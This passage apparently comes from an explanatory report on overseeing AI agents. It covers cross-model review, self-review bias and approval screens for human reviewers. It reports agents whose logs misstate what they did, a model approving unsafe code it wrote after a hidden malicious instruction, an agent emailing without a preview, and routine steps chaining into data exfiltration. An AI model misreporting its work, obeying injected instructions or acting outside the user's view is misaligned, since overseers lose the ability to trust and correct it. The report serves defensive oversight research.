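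In those tests, the share of false claims that both checkers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% when the models came from different families. Under another method of reading the models' judgements, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The checkers were simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity and judged fixed statements, so errors could be more or less correlated when one model reviews another's actions.

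A second review by a different model can still help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. A program matched each review's findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand.

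Starting the review in a new conversation is an easier precaution. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models often judged an action more leniently if it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own work. In one test, this made a model five times more likely to approve unsafe code that it had written after reading a hidden malicious instruction. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect by itself. The leniency came mostly from reviewing in the same conversation, so starting a new one makes the check more independent even with the same model.

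Facts from outside the models may help more than another opinion. In Cuadron and Gupta's main test, telling the model only that verification had failed, then allowing one repair attempt, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. For two of the models, naming the failed tests once helped as much as about three rounds of rejection without details. The feedback came from hidden tests, which most companies don't have, but a person who rejects an action can do something similar by telling the agent what is wrong.

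### What an approver needs to see

Asking people for approval at a better moment doesn't necessarily make them better at spotting mistakes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods for computer-use agents, in which the choice of method affected how many problem actions people encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them.

People can also check carefully but in the wrong place. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. In 71 cases the code had a hidden defect but passed the supplied checks, and participants fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%). In the ten-step example, a reviewer with that detection rate would leave an error in 24% of runs.

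Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases. Often they reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code, neither of which was likely to expose the defect. For example, one program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill, so only a test that included a refund would show the problem. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

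Knowledge of the subject helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, though each group had only six or seven people. The share of defects fixed also rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants saw how their first three solutions had done. Practice may explain part of that rise, but the improvement suggests that companies should tell approvers which errors they missed.

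A log of the agent's steps is weak evidence. In one of the studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a participant believed a log entry saying that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart held only two. In another, 12 people judged whether an agent's answers were correct. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The list's real benefit may be smaller, because the tasks differed between displays and a later test of a similar list found no meaningful gain in accuracy.

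People who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. This complicates the hospital guide's advice to show reviewers the agent's clinical reasoning as well as its recommendation. The reasoning can expose a false assumption, but it can also prime the reviewer to agree. Showing the facts first, and the reasoning only after the reviewer has formed a view, might reduce that priming while still helping the reviewer catch some false assumptions.

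An action may also look harmless until someone considers the steps before it. For example, a user might let an agent read customer records and send email, but forbid it to send customer data outside the company. Reading the records, saving them to a file and attaching "report.csv" to a message could each pass as routine. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that shows the user's original request, the exact action and what that action would complete. The underlying system traces where the data came from, and it sharply reduced the number of unsafe effects when it could block actions itself.

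*When Agents Act Unwatched* also recommends that the prompt show the exact effect and the remaining alternatives, because a vague request leaves the user to investigate. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, almost all of them disliked one task because the agent sent an email without showing it to them first. The paper concludes that a preview matters most after the agent has prepared an action and before it carries it out.

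For the father and son in the customer database, a good prompt would show the two records side by side, taken directly from the database, with the different birth dates and email addresses highlighted. It would warn that HubSpot can't separate the records once they are merged, and offer to skip this pair while the agent continues with the rest. The approver could then recognise that the records belong to different people without relying on the agent's claim that they match.
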